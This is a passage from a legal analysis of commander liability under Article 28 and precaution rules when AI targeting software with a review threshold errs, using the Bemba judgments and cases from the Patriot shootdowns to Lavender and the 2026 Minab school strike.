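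Comparing a sample of the software's answers with the truth gives the checkers an error rate. They would learn more about possible crimes if they also recorded what the strike officer had on the screen, including any warnings, and how long the officer took to respond. Those records could show that somebody in the strike cell is ignoring evidence of civilians.

If a commander refuses to have a sample taken, the reason matters. Suppose a staff officer proposes the 80 checks and the commander says no because a written error rate would be awkward in an investigation. That is wilful blindness, which means suspecting the truth and avoiding confirmation of it. The Čelebići judges said that knowledge may be presumed if a superior had the means to obtain it "but deliberately refrained from doing so". That rule doesn't apply if the commander says no because the reviewers are already working nights,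 or never thinks of sampling at all. In the judges' view, failing to stay informed or to set up monitoring may lead to military discipline but not necessarily to criminal liability. At the ICC, either refusal could count as a failure to secure knowledge, although a court would still have to consider whether a careful commander with that staff would have done better.

A commander who avoids learning the error rate is wilfully blind to errors, but a court could not presume from this that the commander knew of crimes. It would need some reason to think the commander suspected crimes, such as an earlier complaint about the strike cell.

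Rank affects how much a commander must check personally. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison argue that senior commanders are in principle entitled to rely on the officers below them to control troops. A general who receives a monthly assurance that someone has tested the threshold could rely on that assurance until there was reason to doubt it. The officer who gives the assurance without having run the test is in a much worse position.

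### Unread reports and audit logs

Information can count against a commander who never looked at it. Under Čelebići, it need only have been provided or available to the superior, who need not have "actually acquainted himself with" it. An unread test report in the commander's inbox therefore counts. Otherwise, commanders could protect themselves by not reading their reports.

An audit log, the automatic record of what a system did and when, is harder to classify. In the worked example, the log would list each proposal, its score and the time the software released it. It wouldn't show whether the man was a civilian, so a commander who read every line would still not learn the error rate. The log becomes informative when someone compares it with what investigators later found. Buchan and Tsagourias add that a court cannot infer actual knowledge from reports that are incomplete, unintelligible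 or too large and complex to manage. They are writing about cyber weapons that send data back to their operators, but the point applies equally to a million-line audit log.

The table applies the two tests to different records. It covers only notice of errors, and a prosecutor would still have to connect the errors to crimes.

| Record | "Had reason to know" | "Should have known" |
|---|---|---|
| Test report in the commander's inbox, unread | On notice | On notice |
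| Weekly rejection figures from reviewers | Probably on notice | On notice |
| Raw logs that nobody has analysed | Doubtful | Depends on whether analysis was practicable |
| Test report that only the developer has | Not on notice | Depends on whether a careful commander would have asked for it |
| No test of the threshold at all | Not on notice, unless the commander avoided one deliberately | Probably should have known |

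The choice of court matters most in the bottom rows. Under the tribunals' test, the developer's silence protects the commander. Under the ICC's pre-trial reading it may not, since Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the standard requires commanders to learn what their weapons can and cannot do, and that lack of technical expertise is no excuse. In their view, once a report of a software defect has been published, or the weapon has misidentified a target during a training exercise, the commander "should have known" that crimes were about to happen or already had. That goes too far for the worked example, because they treat the weapon as the subordinate and its errors as its crimes. If the subordinates are human, a defect report gives the commander notice only about the software.

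### Negligence and opaque systems

The tribunals rejected negligence as a standard partly out of fairness. Under command responsibility, a superior can be convicted of murders that other people committed, and many lawyers think carelessness alone is too little fault for that. The Canadian legal scholar Darryl Robinson disagrees in *A Justification of Command Responsibility* (2017). He argues that the "should have known" standard tracks personal blame better than the tribunals' tests do. He understands criminal negligence as a gross departure from what a person in the commander's position owes to others. Commanders take charge of an extremely dangerous activity, so they have a duty to find out what their troops are doing. A test that requires the commander to have had information can acquit one who arranged matters so badly that no reports arrived.

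A review threshold illustrates Robinson's point. Suppose two commanders use the same software with the same error rate. One commissioned a test but did not read the report, and the other never commissioned a test. Under Čelebići, only the first is on notice of the errors. Yet the second seems no less to blame, and perhaps more.

One objection is that AI systems may be too opaque for any commander to meet the standard. Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that "should have known" becomes "impossible for a commander to meet" when AI-enabled systems perform various tasks within a mission. Jenks gives several reasons in his post for the Lieber Institute. A system that keeps learning in the field may learn the wrong thing because of an enemy ruse, or misclassify an object the enemy has designed to fool it. Some unpredictability may even be desirable, since a predictable force is easier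 to counter. Developers and testers have also built their own tolerance for risk into the system before the commander receives it.

Jenks and Roff would shift criminal liability for foreseeable errors to the officials who approved the weapon, an approach they call "acquisition accountability". If nobody could have foreseen the errors, Jenks accepts that nobody would be criminally liable for the first accidents, just as with unforeseeable human error.

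The objection is strong when it concerns a particular failure. No commander could have predicted that the software would mistake this man for a fighter, and perhaps no engineer could explain it afterwards. But people can measure how often a system is wrong without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribe drugs they only partly understand because someone has counted how many patients got better. The headquarters can likewise estimate the software's error rate by checking a sample of unreviewed outputs. The argument about inherited risk tolerance is also weaker here than for a weapon that arrives with its limits fixed, since the commander approved the 0.6 threshold.

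An error rate measured in spring may no longer hold in autumn if the enemy has started moving fighters in school buses. A commander who tested the system properly and keeps sampling will still miss the first few errors of a new kind. The negligence standard already allows for this, at least on paper. The Blaškić trial judges excused commanders who had exercised due diligence, and Buchan and Tsagourias would excuse one who assessed the information reasonably and still reached the wrong conclusion. They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy an untested weapon, or use any weapon in an environment where its behaviour can't be reliably predicted. The standard is less harsh than the objection assumes, provided that judges can resist hindsight when a family has died and nobody ran an easy test.

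A fair negligence standard also requires some agreement about what careful commanders do. Jenks and Roff point out that the doctrine cannot work unless other officers can assess whether a colleague acted reasonably, and they want states to train their forces broadly enough to make that possible. Any experienced officer can say what should have happened with a drunken platoon, but officers have no comparable consensus about how many unreviewed outputs a headquarters should sample each week, or what error rate should make it stop. A commander who sampled none could call other commanders as witnesses, who might truthfully testify that they had sampled none either.

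## What a commander had to do, and whether failing to do it caused the harm

Besides knowledge, the prosecutor must prove that the accused superior did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" against the crimes, whether by preventing them, repressing them or reporting them to the authorities. One test of a measure is whether a diligent colleague would have taken it, so commanders who admit that they sampled no unreviewed outputs would help the defence on this element too. In the original worked example there was probably no crime to prevent, so this section returns to the version in which the strike officer bombs the house after an analyst has warned that it belongs to a schoolteacher. This time the commander had already heard complaints that the strike cell ignored such warnings.

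### The Bemba acquittal

The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) gives the fullest guidance on the measures a commander must take. After reports of crimes by his soldiers, Bemba set up an inquiry and a commission, sent a mission to the town of Sibut, gave a speech to the troops and wrote to the UN's representative in the country. His movement also held a court-martial. The trial judges still convicted him because they found these measures too limited and thought he had taken them mainly to protect the movement's image. Three of the five appeal judges held that this assessment was unreasonable, and acquitted him.

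The majority wrote that a commander does not have to use "every single conceivable measure". Commanders may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, including its effect on current operations, and may choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to prevent or repress the crimes. The judges also warned against hindsight, saying that a trial court cannot infer a failure by comparing the crimes with a list of things the commander might have done. The court has to identify the specific measure that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken in those circumstances. The accused does not have to prove that his own measures were sufficient.

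Prosecutors must also give notice of the measures they say the commander should have taken. The trial judges had said that Bemba should have moved his troops away from civilians, but the charges did not mention this, so the majority refused to count it. In the worked example, a charge that the commander "failed to oversee the AI" would be too vague. The prosecutor would have to allege, for example, that after the second complaint the commander should have ordered the strike cell to stop whenever an analyst objected to a target.

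Whether a commander's measures were adequate also depends on the scale of the crimes. The majority reasoned that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might still have been adequate against the 20 for which a court convicts. Commanders must act in good faith, but a measure does not become inadequate because the commander also wanted to protect the reputation of the troops. Similarly, random checks do not become inadequate because a commander ordered them mostly to have something to show investigators.

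In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, the two judges accepted much of this as a description of the law, though they thought the words "necessary" and "reasonable" already covered it. They doubted that what a commander should have done is any less hypothetical than what he could have done, since both concern measures nobody took. Their main complaint was that the majority had overturned the findings of a trial with 77 witnesses after looking at a small fraction of the evidence, and had then acquitted Bemba without working out for itself which measures were reasonable. That last criticism is serious for anyone who wants to use the judgment as a guide, because the judgment explains how a court can err in assessing measures but contains no example of a ​correct assessment.

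### A commander far from the software

The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's position as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. One witness said that an inquiry team included Central Africans because they could talk to local people more easily. The majority took this as a sign that Bemba's power to investigate was limited. The dissenters replied that a mixed team shows how he could overcome the difficulty of investigating abroad, which seems the more natural reading.

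Critics outside the court have also challenged the remoteness argument. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that general distinctions based on location would let remote commanders shirk their duties. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" call for high expectations, and that the majority "placed the bar quite low".

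Even on the majority's view, distance from the software is a poor excuse. Bemba struggled to get investigators to witnesses abroad, whereas a general on another continent can order the strike cell to hold unreviewed proposals with a single message, without understanding the model. The majority's reasoning applies better to the investigation after the strike. If the family's house stands in enemy territory, nobody from the headquarters can interview the neighbours, and a court should not blame the commander for relying on satellite images to investigate.

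It also applies when a coalition partner runs the software and will not release its logs. The commander can still ask for them. Bemba said he had written to the Central African prime minister to request an international inquiry, and the majority held that the trial judges were wrong to ignore the letter. A refused request may therefore count in a commander's favour, at least if he or she then does everything possible without the logs.

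What a commander must do depends on rank. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, in their separate opinion to the ICC judgment, place the main obligation on the perpetrators' immediate commander. A senior commander's job is to make sure that the officers directly below can do theirs, and to replace or strengthen any who cannot. A general three levels above the strike cell would therefore have to check that a competent officer is in charge of the threshold and the cell, but would not have to choose between a threshold of 0.6 and one of 0.7.

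### The duty as a list of acts

At a minimum, a commander should approve the review threshold in writing, with the date, the reason for choosing it and the error figures available at the time. Signing does not directly protect anyone, but someone has to look at the figures first, and a court can later judge the commander by what he or she knew that day. The approval should expire with each software update, since the update may change the scores.

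A commander can find out whether the value is still tolerable by checking a random sample of unreviewed outputs. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*, Steiner (2016), one of the judges who convicted Bemba, treats this kind of work as part of controlling troops properly. Her examples include setting up an effective reporting system and monitoring whether it works. She adds that neglecting this general duty isn't enough for a conviction, because the commander must also have failed to take specific measures against the crimes.

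The "second pair of eyes" rule from The Cove would bring in a second authority. It is one of five "exemplars" that the 2026 article offers for units to test, not Australian policy. Each unit would decide what triggers the rule, who the second authority is and how much delay is acceptable. In the worked example, a rule triggered by a high risk score would have missed the man, because the software had scored him as low risk, but one triggered by expected civilian casualties might have covered him, since his family was at home.

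The second officer also needs new information to review. The same article suggests five questions for the legal officer, the first of which is whether the target is lawful based on the available verification "independent of the AI". In the worked example, the legal officer would have had to answer that there was no other verification.

Logging changes to the threshold takes little effort. The log should show who changed it, when and on whose authority, and which version of the model was running. Without that information, investigators may be unable to tell whether a strike happened under the old threshold or the new one, and each officer can blame another. The Cove's version also records, for each AI-derived strike, the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data.

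After an alarm, the commander has to decide how much to stop. Trabucco and Larsen would have the commander stop using the system at the first reasonable doubt about its reliability. The Bemba majority would allow the commander to suspend only one kind of target, or only unreviewed outputs, if the alarm is limited to those and the partial suspension can reasonably be expected to work. Promising a software upgrade, of the kind that followed the Minab strike, does not affect the proposals already in the queue.

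The commander's last duty is to investigate a suspicious strike and report it to whoever can prosecute. The Bemba majority protects commanders who hand the matter to independent investigators. A court can hold an inquiry's shortcomings against the commander only if they were serious, the commander was aware of them, and he or she had the material ability and the authority to correct them. If investigators looking into the strike on the schoolteacher's house never asked what the strike officer had on the screen, that would be a serious shortcoming that a commander who read the report would notice.

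Most of these acts reduce errors, whereas Article 28 requires measures against crimes. The measures that best fit the article concern the strike officer rather than the threshold. The commander could have ordered the cell to stop whenever an analyst objected, and could have removed anyone who ignored the order.

### Precautions and weapons reviews

The law on precautions deals with errors more directly. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. These duties apply even if no subordinate committed a crime, so they cover the original worked example, in which everyone made an honest mistake.

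States usually interpret "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The headquarters' staff may have been unable to verify 1,000 targets a week, but nobody forced it to strike that many. The duty to verify would mean very little if an armed force could set any pace it liked and then plead that the pace left no time for verification. A commander under attack may have no choice about the pace, but there is more time to verify a proposal to bomb a man at home a few hours later than to respond to a missile already in the air.

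Failing to take feasible precautions breaks the law of war, but the Rome Statute does not list it as a separate crime. The ICC therefore cannot convict someone solely for breaking this rule, even though it is the rule that best fits a badly chosen threshold. A prosecutor could still use the breach as evidence, for instance that an attacker did not care whom he hit.

Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. It obliges the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers do this, normally before any commander receives the system. Software that proposes targets may not be a weapon, but it can be part of a method of warfare. A review is also reliable only for the version it examined. The Cove reports an academic debate over whether decision-support software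 needs a new review when its developer updates, retrains or replaces the model, and proposes that Australia publish a rule on when to hold one.

Changing the threshold is not on that list, although moving it from 0.6 to 0.7 may affect civilians more than a routine update does. A full legal review for every change would be unworkable in war. The lawyers could approve a range, so that a commander may choose any value between, say, 0.5 and 0.65 but needs a new review to go outside it. Anyone who set the threshold to 0.7 without that review would struggle to defend it as an ordinary command decision.

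### What national policies add

The US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, whereas the software in the worked example only proposes targets to people. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, sees a regulatory gap here. In *The End of the Loop*, he writes that the United States has not expressly adopted a universal standard for AI in targeting, and that the rules for AI in target development are incomplete. He wants the Pentagon to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard and to stop asking whether a human is in the loop. He argues that this question sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement and leaves out what people did earlier in the process. Choosing a threshold value is one of those earlier steps.

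The November 2024 version of the British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 requires "appropriate human oversight". Australia's March 2026 policy requires lawfulness (including Article 36 reviews), adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. According to an article in The Cove, the policy does not yet define an operational standard, and Australia was not among the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

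None of these phrases tells an officer how many outputs may go unreviewed. Two headquarters could review 20% and 80% of outputs, and both could call it appropriate oversight. The Bemba majority compares the accused with a reasonably diligent commander in comparable circumstances. A detailed rule on sampling or on changes to the threshold would give judges a reference point for that comparison, although breaking a policy is not in itself a war crime and following one is not a complete defence.

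### "As a result of"

Once the prosecutor has identified a measure that the commander should have taken, the next question is whether failing to take it caused the crime. Article 28 makes commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control "as a result of" a failure to exercise control properly. In ordinary criminal law, the usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct. When the accused failed to act, the court has to imagine what would have happened if they had acted.

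The judges in the Bemba case never agreed on what the phrase requires. It is grammatically ambiguous. It could mean that the crimes must result from the commander's failure, or that the commander's responsibility must result from that failure, in which case the failure need not have caused the crimes. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison report that the English, Russian, Arabic and Spanish texts allow both readings, while the French and Chinese texts seem to favour the second.

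In 2009, the pre-trial judges required a causal link, but held that a commander's failure met this requirement if it had increased the risk of the crimes. The trial judges thought the link would clearly exist if proper control would have prevented the crimes. They added that the law requires less than that, but didn't say how much less. Steiner would require a high probability that the crimes would not have happened if the commander had acted properly. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki* (2016), Ozaki also required a link, and looked at whether the crimes were a reasonably foreseeable result of the commander's failure.

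On appeal, Monageng and Hofmański adopted Steiner's test. They rejected a strict "but for" test because one can nearly always imagine some unlikely event that would have led to the crime anyway, and because subordinates make their own decisions. They also thought it would be wrong to hold commanders responsible for crimes they had no personal connection to.

Van den Wyngaert and Morrison concluded that Article 28 requires no causal link. One of their reasons is that a failure to report a crime comes too late to have caused it. If causation were necessary, a commander who covered up the first murder in a series could never be liable for that murder. The pre-trial judges had answered that failing to punish one crime can help to cause the next. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison accepted that this is possible, but only if the later perpetrators knew that the commander had left the first crime unpunished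 and this significantly influenced their decision. In the worked example, the prosecutor would need evidence that the strike officer had seen colleagues ignore warnings without being punished.

They also reject the theory that raising the risk of a harm is enough to count as causing it. They argue that a commander who does nothing leaves the risk where it was, and that failing to reduce a risk is not the same as causing the harm. This objection holds for a commander who inherits a threshold of 0.6 and leaves it alone, but not for one who raises it to 0.7. Before that change, a wrong proposal scoring 0.65 went to a reviewer, who had an 80% chance of catching the error. Afterwards it goes straight to the strike cell, so the commander's action has increased the danger to the person targeted.

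The fifth appeal judge, Chile Eboe-Osuji, discussed omissions in his own opinion to the ICC (2018) judgment. One of his examples is an English railway gatekeeper convicted of manslaughter in 1902 because he left a crossing gate open and a train hit a cart. Eboe-Osuji also argued that commanders are not bystanders, because they create danger by training, arming and deploying their troops. One could say the same of a commander who puts targeting software into service. The gatekeeper comparison is weaker, because a closed gate would almost certainly have stopped the cart, whereas a reviewer often misses the error.

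### A 40% chance of survival

In the illustrative week, ten wrong outputs reached the strike cell without review, including the one about the man. If the same staff had reviewed 500 outputs instead of 200, they would have seen eight of those ten and caught four. If we know nothing else about his case, wider review would have given him a 40% chance of being spared. If the strike officer's act was a crime, a reviewer who rejected the proposal would also have prevented that crime.

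| Causal test | Supported by | Result at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The crime would not have happened otherwise | Trial judges, as more than the law requires | Not met |
| High probability that it would not have happened | Steiner; Monageng and Hofmański | Not met |
| The failure increased the risk | Pre-trial judges | Met, for this man |
| The crime was reasonably foreseeable | Ozaki | Depends on what was known about the strike cell |
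| No causal link needed | Van den Wyngaert and Morrison | Does not matter |

A prosecutor might try to avoid the problem by combining the cases. If wider review would have given each of the ten people an independent 40% chance of being spared, the probability that it would have spared at least one of them is 1 − 0.6^10, or about 99.4%. The narrower review therefore almost certainly caused at least one death, but nobody can say whose. A criminal court convicts people of particular killings, and each of the ten would more likely than not have died anyway. Some legal systems would let a family claim compensation in civil court for a lost chance of survival.

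A more basic objection is that the pre-trial judges' test doesn't specify whose risk counts. Wider review with the same staff would spare four of those ten people but kill twelve others, so total errors would rise from 18 to 26. Before anyone knows the scores, a civilian whom the software has wrongly proposed has a 36% chance of being struck under the narrower review and a 52% chance under the wider one. The narrower review therefore increased the risk to this man but reduced it for wrongly targeted civilians as a group.

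The stricter value was therefore not a reasonable measure for a commander who couldn't get more reviewers and had good evidence that a longer queue would make them miss half the errors. Blaming the commander for not adopting it would be the hindsight that the Bemba majority warned about, because the stricter value seems attractive only to someone who already knows that this man's score was low. The answer would be different if reviewers would have kept catching more than two-thirds of the errors. A commander who never found out how well reviewers coped, but whose narrower review happened to be the better choice, could still defeat a charge based on the threshold value, because the prosecutor has to show that the alternative was reasonable. Steiner would still count the failure to find out as a lapse in proper control.

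But the commander had other options, and whether failing to act caused the harm depends on which option the prosecutor argues the commander should have taken. The figures below assume that reviewers with enough time catch 80% of the errors they see, including errors with low risk scores.

| Measure | Chance that this man is spared | Errors that pass in the week |
|---|---|---|
| Review 500 outputs with the same staff | 40% | 26 |
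| Add staff to check 80 unreviewed outputs at random | 8% | About 17 |
| Add three or four reviewers and check everything | 80% | 10 |
| Hold every unreviewed proposal | Nearly 100% that week | 8 |
| Stop whenever an analyst objects | Nearly 100% if the cell obeys | Just under 18 |

Random checks have almost no chance of saving a particular person in the week they take place. They help when the commander acts on the results, so a prosecutor would have to prove both that earlier samples would have revealed the errors and that a careful commander would then have suspended the releases. Hiring reviewers might satisfy the high-probability test, but only in a case against someone with the power to hire them. Holding every unreviewed proposal would very probably have saved the man, but it would have delayed about 790 correct proposals along with the ten wrong ones. The Bemba majority allows a commander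 to take that delay into account.

The order to stop when an analyst objects is the strongest candidate for a measure against the crime. It would have imposed very little burden, the complaints had given the commander a reason to issue it, and it would very probably have prevented this strike. It is also an exercise of control over the forces themselves, as the wording of Article 28 requires. But it would have helped only in the version with a warning, because no analyst objected in the original example. There, the measures that could have saved the family are those that would have made a reviewer examine the man's proposal or kept it from reaching the strike cell.

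## Six military cases and who was held to account

No court is known to have convicted a commander over an error that a review threshold let through, so the nearest evidence is what happened after real mistakes. Three of the six cases below reportedly involved AI: the Lavender system in Gaza, the strike on the school in Minab and the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. Of these, only Lavender reportedly used a score with an adjustable cut-off. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had no AI in the modern sense, but they applied preset classification rules. No AI or threshold has been reported in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, which are included only because they show how the US military treats its own people after a lethal misidentification.

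### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, destroyed two coalition jets. On 23 March 2003, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

The Patriot's software compares everything its radar tracks with preset criteria. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, were broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide. A Tornado jet descending to land met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was likely to have.

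The crew served as a human check. They sent the aircraft an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

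In the second case, the effect of an officer's order depended on a separate setting, automatic mode. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's launchers were on standby, so they could not fire, when the software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, apparently as a preparation. But the battery was set to fire automatically and only standby had been preventing a launch, so the order caused it to fire.

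In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that electronic identification had performed very poorly in the war and poorly in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Commanders therefore had notice of errors but not of crimes, because mistaking an ally's aircraft for an enemy missile is not a war crime. Nobody is publicly known to have faced criminal charges. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

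### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired 211 shells at a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given US forces its coordinates days earlier. The crew meant to hit a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized.

The preset safeguard was a no-strike list, a database of protected sites. According to US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, the crew took off early, without a proper briefing or the list. The coordinates they received led them to an open field, so they searched for a building that fitted a verbal description and settled on the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram, where officers had access to the list but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry.

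MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, and headquarters took roughly another 17 minutes to understand what was happening. The officers already had information they had not used before the call. Once MSF called, they knew that somebody was shelling a hospital, and the obvious step was to order a halt.

Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative punishments ranging from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command, but none faced criminal charges. Investigators found that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. His reasoning leaves out recklessness, which the judges in Galić accepted as enough. A prosecutor following Galić would have had to find out whether anyone in the aircraft or on the ground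 had seriously doubted the target and carried on.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Observers had followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours, believing he was preparing another bombing, and thought the water containers he loaded were explosives.

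In this case, the military had preset a standard of proof. The strike required "reasonable certainty" about the target, and the commander believed he had it. Several people watched the video, so there was far more human review than in the worked example, but they interpreted each new observation in light of what they already believed.

Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but he thought observers could easily have missed the child in real time. He recommended assigning people to challenge the identification of a target before a strike. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody. His spokesman described "a breakdown in process" and denied that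 negligence or misconduct was to blame.

The difference from Kunduz is hard to justify by the harm or by the sincerity of the people involved, who in both cases believed they were attacking the enemy. But investigators in Kunduz could point to particular omissions, such as leaving without the no-strike list, while the mistake in Kabul was a belief that everyone shared, which made it harder to assign to anyone. Recording a name and date beside a threshold value would put investigators closer to their position in Kunduz, at least if somebody had broken a rule in choosing the value.

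### Lavender in Gaza

The main account of Lavender comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham for an investigation published in April 2024 by *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Developers had trained it on data about known operatives, and it looked for similar features in everyone else, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often.

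The army then chose a cut-off. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, but one source said the number kept changing because it depended on where officers set the cut-off for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Another said officers were under constant pressure to supply more targets, and on days when too few people scored above the cut-off, they attacked people with lower scores.

The cut-off determined who became a possible target and, unlike the review threshold in the worked example, did not exempt anyone from human review. That review was reportedly a 20-second check that the target was male, and personnel did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. The cut-off and the brief check could therefore let through much the same errors as a threshold with no check. Other software signalled when a man marked as a target had gone home, and the army often bombed him there.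 The sources said the army would accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

The error rate is the most important part of the account for command responsibility. According to the sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its general use. If the sample was 300 people, the true error rate at that threshold was probably between about 7% and 13%. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 out of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked.

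The error rate may have been higher, because lowering the bar adds the people the system is least sure about. Suppose the army tested the system when 20,000 people were above the bar and found that 10% of them were wrongly identified. If it then added 17,000 people, of whom 25% were wrongly identified, the error rate for the whole list would rise to about 17%. A commander who still quoted 10% would be relying on a test of the original, shorter list.

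The Israeli military disputes most of this. In a statement that the *Guardian* published on 3 April 2024, it called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions and the army's own additional restrictions.

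The statement also said that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians, and that the army attacks only military targets and operatives. It said commanders assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually rather than by category, and did not strike when the expected harm was excessive. According to the military, they had to judge this on the information they had before the strike, not in hindsight. The military also said it tried to reduce civilian harm as far as circumstances allowed and examined exceptional incidents. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

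No court has tested either version. They are partly compatible, because a database that ranks people could be what the officers called Lavender, and a directive to verify each target doesn't show how long anyone spent checking. But the two versions contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant.

If the officers are right, their superiors had much clearer warning of errors than the commander in the worked example, because someone had taken the sample and reported the result. A known 10% chance that a man is a civilian, with a check that could not reveal whether he was, also supports an allegation of recklessness in each strike better than a one-in-80 chance does. A prosecutor might have a still stronger case by charging disproportionate attacks instead of relying on the identification error, since accepting 15 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter can be challenged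 even when the man really is a fighter.

Nobody is publicly known to have been punished over Lavender. In November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly for their alleged responsibility as civilian superiors for attacks intentionally directed at civilians. The judges said the material before them allowed such findings for only two incidents, and their public announcement did not mention Lavender. Both men reject the accusations.

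### Minab: what is known about the strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death tolls range from 156 to almost 200.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes satellite images showing that a fence separated the two by 2016 and that the school had its own entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. Video and fragments point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to operate in this war.

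The US has still not formally accepted responsibility. Rona (2026) wrote in March, in *The Iranian School Strike*, that the Pentagon had accepted it, but Airwars records that by June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. An unnamed official told NPR that a general outside the chain of command was leading it (quoted in Lawfare).

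In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing the Pentagon to publish the results. That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited CNN as saying that investigators had interviewed service members but a related intelligence review was running late. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

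### Minab: what officials reportedly knew

The explanation of how a school stayed on the target list therefore comes from leaks. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the building as military, and Central Command's staff reportedly used that classification without checking it against current images.

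CNN reported in July that commanders had also ignored warnings about old data. 袁 (2026) summarises the report for China's state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Two target databases showed that information on targets in Iran needed updating before use. Senior officers set this aside for expediency, while the Pentagon's leadership pressed for more targets. Staff were short of time and first updated "higher-tier" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could threaten US forces. Many "lower-tier" targets, including the school, went forward on old information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that officials knew the cause within days: "It was obviously old info."

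The tiers are the closest thing in this case to a review threshold because they determined which targets got a fresh check, though nobody has reported that software assigned them or that they depended on a numerical score. They also ranked targets by the danger to American forces, which is a poor guide to how likely a record is to be wrong. A missile launcher's location needs constant updating because it moves, but a building's use can also change, and a single recent photograph might have revealed the playground.

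The reported role of AI has changed. In March, unnamed officials told reporters that AI was unlikely to be the cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In September, Bloomberg described the unpublished Pentagon review as listing over-reliance on AI among several failures. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that review in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. Its title is misleading, because the text gives old intelligence and staff cuts as much weight as AI. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody responsible for that work reviewed the site.

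More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

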